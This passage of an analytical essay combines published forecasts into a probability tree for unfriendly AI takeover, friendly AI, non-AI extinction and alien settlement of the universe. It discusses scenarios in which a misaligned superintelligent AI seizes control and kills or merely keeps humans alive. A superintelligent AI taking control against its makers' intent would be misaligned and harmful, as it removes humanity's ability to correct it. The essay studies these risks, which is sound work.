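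An alien AI counts as friendly here if people would endorse its aims on reflection, even if its developers intended something else. The dispute is over how often this would happen by luck, and Soares thinks it hardly ever would. He is about 90% confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AI systems, fewer than 1% would be conscious. If consciousness turned out to be common in such systems, he would expect misaligned AI to produce good outcomes more often.

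Human control would not guarantee a conscious future either. John expects our descendants to care little about whether their computers are conscious, because they will mostly use AI for practical purposes. They could fill the galaxies with machines that feel nothing, an outcome much like the one Soares expects from a misaligned AI.

Soares expects little from trying to create a worthy successor by imitating evolution, for example by putting many AI systems together and rewarding those that multiplied. He thinks the resulting AI would still kill people, and that the approach would make almost no progress even towards a future as good as the average alien's, because AI differs so much from living things and the artificial environment would differ from nature in many other ways.

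An AI that spared people might not be much more valuable than one that did not. Forethought describes a superintelligent AI that takes control and keeps humans alive, as humans have done with giant pandas, but creates almost nothing of value with the rest of the universe.

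## One calculation with all four outcomes

A probability tree can combine the estimates for AI, for other causes of extinction and for aliens. Its first stage covers what ends or settles the human era. If that is extinction from a cause other than AI, a second stage covers whether anyone else settles the territory humanity would have taken. The tree needs four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
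|---|---|---|
| a | Chance that humanity dies out from a non-AI cause before anyone builds superintelligent AI | 2% |
| b | Chance of unfriendly AI if humanity avoids that | 10% |
| c | Chance of friendly AI if humanity avoids that | 30% |
| r | Chance that others later settle the region if humanity dies out | 64% |

The values of b and c assume only that humanity escapes early extinction, not that anyone builds superintelligent AI. The mixed outcome includes futures without superintelligent AI, as well as those in which no AI gains lasting control.

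| Outcome | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly AI | (1 − a) × b | 9.8% |
| Friendly AI | (1 − a) × c | 29.4% |
| Mixed outcome | (1 − a) × (1 − b − c) | 58.8% |
| Non-AI extinction, then other settlers | a × r | 1.28% |
| Non-AI extinction, no successor | a × (1 − r) | 0.72% |

The 10% and 30% are illustrative, but the 2% is close to a published figure. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance that humanity would die out, or almost die out, by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, which leaves about 2 for all other causes.

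The tree has no branch for an alien AI that arrives before any of these events. Cook's high-end estimate of that probability, 2.5 in a million over the next 1,000 years, would not change any figure in the table. Even Barnett's estimate of 0.1–0.2% for a dangerous radio message over the same period would lower the combined probability of the other outcomes by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### What the 64% stands for

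The 64% is the average share of humanity's territory that aliens would later reach, according to a simulation that relies on SIA. Using it as the probability that aliens settle the region means assuming that they take either all of humanity's share or none of it. If they instead took exactly 64% in every possible world, the average would be the same, but an alien successor would be certain and the 0.72% for "no successor" would fall to zero.

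The figure also leaves out the chance of a second technological species on Earth, which would raise r. Under SSA with Cook's balanced starting view, the chance that expanding aliens exist within reach is only about 15%. With r at 15%, the illustrative chance of extinction followed by other settlers drops to 0.3%, and the chance of extinction with no successor rises to 1.7%.

### Three sets of published inputs

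None of the surveys asked the same people for all four inputs, so a tree based on published figures needs further assumptions. The value of r stays at 64% in all three sets because none of these forecasters estimated it.

#### Superforecasters

The value of a is 0.62%, which is the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction from any cause minus their median for extinction from AI. Using it assumes that any extinction from other causes would happen before superintelligent AI is built.

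Setting b at their 0.38% for extinction from AI leaves out AI takeovers that spare people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and worried experts guessed that extinction was about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. That ratio would raise b to 1.9%.

The tournament has no figure for c, but *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests a possible substitute. Growiec and Prettner chose values for the four steps in their formula that reproduce the superforecasters' 0.38%. They used a 20% chance of transformative AI, followed by 10% each for takeover, misalignment and an aligned AI that people cannot correct. An aligned and correctable AI then ends up in control in

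0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.6%

of cases. Growiec and Prettner warn that these values are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the forecasters.

#### AI researchers

The value of b is 18.3%, the mean chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment in the latest AI Impacts survey. The closest figure for c is the 24% mean chance of an "extremely good" long-run effect in the 2022 survey, though this only roughly matches friendly AI.

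Mean estimates also overstate how worried the typical researcher is. Grace and colleagues found that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, so most gave them a lower chance.

AI Impacts did not ask about other causes of extinction, so the 3% for a is the tournament experts' figure for causes other than AI. It is probably too high, because a covers only the years before superintelligent AI, and the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042.

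#### A pessimist

Growiec and Prettner represent Yudkowsky's position as a 95% chance of transformative AI, followed by certain takeover and certain misalignment. That makes b 95% and c zero. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim certainty, so zero is slightly too low. Some people are even more pessimistic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from effectively zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

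Suppose the pessimist expects superintelligent AI in about 15 years. The tournament experts' 3%, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is about 0.04% a year. Over 15 years that adds up to about 0.6%, which is the value of *a*.

#### Results

| Outcome | Illustrative case | Superforecasters | AI researchers | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly AI | 9.8% | 0.4% | 17.8% | 94.4% |
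| Friendly AI | 29.4% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Mixed outcome | 58.8% | 97.4% | 56.0% | 5.0% |
| Non-AI extinction, then other settlers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Non-AI extinction, no successor | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Across the three published sets of estimates, the chance of unfriendly AI varies by a factor of about 250, but the total chance of non-AI extinction varies only by a factor of 5. Unfriendly AI is more likely than non-AI extinction in the researchers' and the pessimist's estimates, but less likely in the superforecasters'.

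The superforecasters' 1.6% for friendly AI is the least reliable number in the table because it covers only AI that takes over. Growiec and Prettner's values leave an 18% chance of transformative AI without a takeover, and some of those futures could include a friendly AI.

The 20% chance of transformative AI is doubtful too. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, their median estimate of the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, which is a lower standard than Growiec and Prettner's.

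If we raise the chance of transformative AI to 90% and lower the chance that it takes over to 2.2%, the risk of doom is still 0.38% and the chance that an aligned AI takes over is still 1.6%. But the chance of transformative AI without a takeover rises from 18% to 88%. The superforecasters' answers are therefore compatible with almost any chance of friendly AI between 1.6% and 90%.

We can also infer very little from the p(doom) of people who are more worried about AI about how likely they think friendly AI is. The earlier example with all four chances at 50% gave a 19% chance of doom and a 6% chance that an aligned AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner match that example to the 20% risk estimate of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. In their illustration for Elon Musk, the chance of doom is similar, at 15%, but the chance that an aligned AI takes over is 65%.

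### Which inputs matter most

To see which input moves each result most, we can return to the illustrative case and change one input at a time. The ranges below come from estimates that people have published:

| Input changed | Unfriendly AI | Friendly AI | Mixed outcome | Extinction, then other settlers | Extinction, no successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from 0.1% to 9% | 10.0% to 9.1% | 30.0% to 27.3% | 59.9% to 54.6% | 0.06% to 5.8% | 0.04% to 3.2% |
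| b from 0.4% to 70% | 0.4% to 68.6% | 29.4% | 68.2% to 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| c from 0% to 54% | 9.8% | 0% to 52.9% | 88.2% to 35.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| r from 15% to 84% | 9.8% | 29.4% | 58.8% | 0.3% to 1.7% | 1.7% to 0.3% |

The range for a runs from the superforecasters' combined figure for nuclear war and engineered pathogens to Ord's total for non-AI causes. Ord's total includes catastrophes short of extinction. The 70% for b is an estimate by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and the 54% for c is the highest value consistent with Christiano's figures.

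Each AI outcome depends almost entirely on its own input. The mixed outcome depends most on b, because it is what remains after the two AI outcomes. Both extinction results depend most on a. Better evidence about aliens would help us estimate what follows an extinction, but not whether friendly or unfriendly AI is more likely.

Changing one input at a time doesn't account for the fact that people's estimates of AI risk and other risks tend to rise and fall together. Combining the highest values of a and b gives a 63.7% chance of unfriendly AI, slightly less than the 68.6% in the table, because humanity would be more likely to die out before building it.

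An action that changes one input can also change another. Suppose governments delayed superintelligent AI by a century to give researchers time to work on alignment. At the tournament experts' rate, non-AI causes would have nearly a 4% chance of killing everyone during the delay, which would raise a from 2% to almost 6%. To bring the combined chance of extinction or unfriendly AI below its original 11.8%, the delay would have to cut b from 10% to less than about 6.4%. At the superforecasters' much lower rate for non-AI causes, cutting b to 9.2% would be enough.

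### What becomes of the mixed outcome

The mixed outcome is the most likely result in three of the four columns, but it may not last. People could live with many limited AI systems for centuries and then build a friendly AI, lose control to an unfriendly one or die in a pandemic. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected such a long interval. Although they thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

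Suppose that each century brings a chance e of a lasting good settlement and a chance h of extinction. A settlement would have to be permanent and make later catastrophes very unlikely, as a friendly AI might. As with the competing hazards earlier, the chance that the good settlement comes first is its own chance divided by the sum of both:

e/(e + h)

If e is 1% and h is 0.25%, the good settlement comes first 80% of the time. The result would be the same if both chances were a hundred times smaller, though the wait would be much longer. The 80% also holds if the two chances change from century to century, as long as their ratio stays the same and one of the events eventually happens.

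Neither h nor e is easy to estimate, and no survey in the comparison included a question about e. If only natural hazards threatened humanity, h would be at most about 0.11% a century, based on the 1-in-87,000 limit. With h at that limit, an e of 1% would lead to a good settlement 90% of the time. If the tournament experts' rate for non-AI causes continued indefinitely, h would be about 3.8% a century, and the same e would lead to a good settlement only 21% of the time.

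The formula also needs a third term, because a mixed outcome can end in unfriendly AI. If the chance of that is u each century, the good settlement comes first with probability e/(e + h + u). With e at 1%, h at 0.25% and u at 0.75%, the good settlement comes first in half of cases, unfriendly AI in 37.5% and extinction in 12.5%. Applied to the illustrative case, this gives:

| Outcome | When the tree ends | After the mixed outcome has ended |
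|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI or another good settlement | 29% | 59% |
| Unfriendly AI | 10% | 32% |
| Non-AI extinction | 2% | 9% |
| Mixed outcome | 59% | 0% |

Non-AI extinction becomes almost five times as likely, though its chance in any one century is only 0.25%. The average wait would be 5,000 years, so a forecast that stopped at 2100 would show none of this.

For the superforecasters, the result depends almost entirely on this later stage, because the mixed outcome has a 97% chance. The sceptics in the institute's study gave severe harm from AI a 30% chance over the next thousand years, or about 3.5% a century if spread evenly. Treating all of that harm as permanent is too pessimistic, because the 30% includes large falls in population or well-being from which people might recover. On that assumption, and with h at 0.25%, a good settlement would need a 3.75% chance a century to be as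 likely as not.

If a good settlement is impossible and h stays constant, extinction is eventually certain, however small h is. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes this point about background hazards, and calculates humanity's expected remaining lifespan as 1 divided by the yearly risk. At 1 in 87,000 a year, that is 87,000 years. If the chance of extinction were instead 1% in the first century and halved in each later one, the total would be about 2%, leaving humanity a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. A lasting settlement therefore has to keep reducing the danger, but does not have to remove it all at once.

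### How aliens could hold most of the universe without reaching Earth

An alien AI can control most of the reachable universe without ending the human era, because it does not need to come to Earth. Expanding civilisations hundreds of millions of light years away would almost certainly not reach Earth in the next few thousand years, but they could fill the galaxies around them long before anyone from Earth got there.

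Suppose expanding aliens are common. On the SIA-based averages, aliens reach 95% of the reachable universe before an AI from Earth could, and 98.2% if nothing from Earth ever expands. In the illustrative case, some AI from Earth expands in at least 39% of futures if both friendly and unfriendly AI leave the planet. Aliens' average share of the reachable universe would then be 95.1% if every mixed future also led to expansion, and 96.9% if none did.

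Expanding aliens would hold most of it on average only if the chance that they are common is above about 53%, assuming they take about 95% when they are common and nothing otherwise. Under SIA, that chance is close to 100% if travel between galaxies is feasible. Under SSA with Cook's balanced starting view, it is 15%, and the average alien share would be only about 14%.
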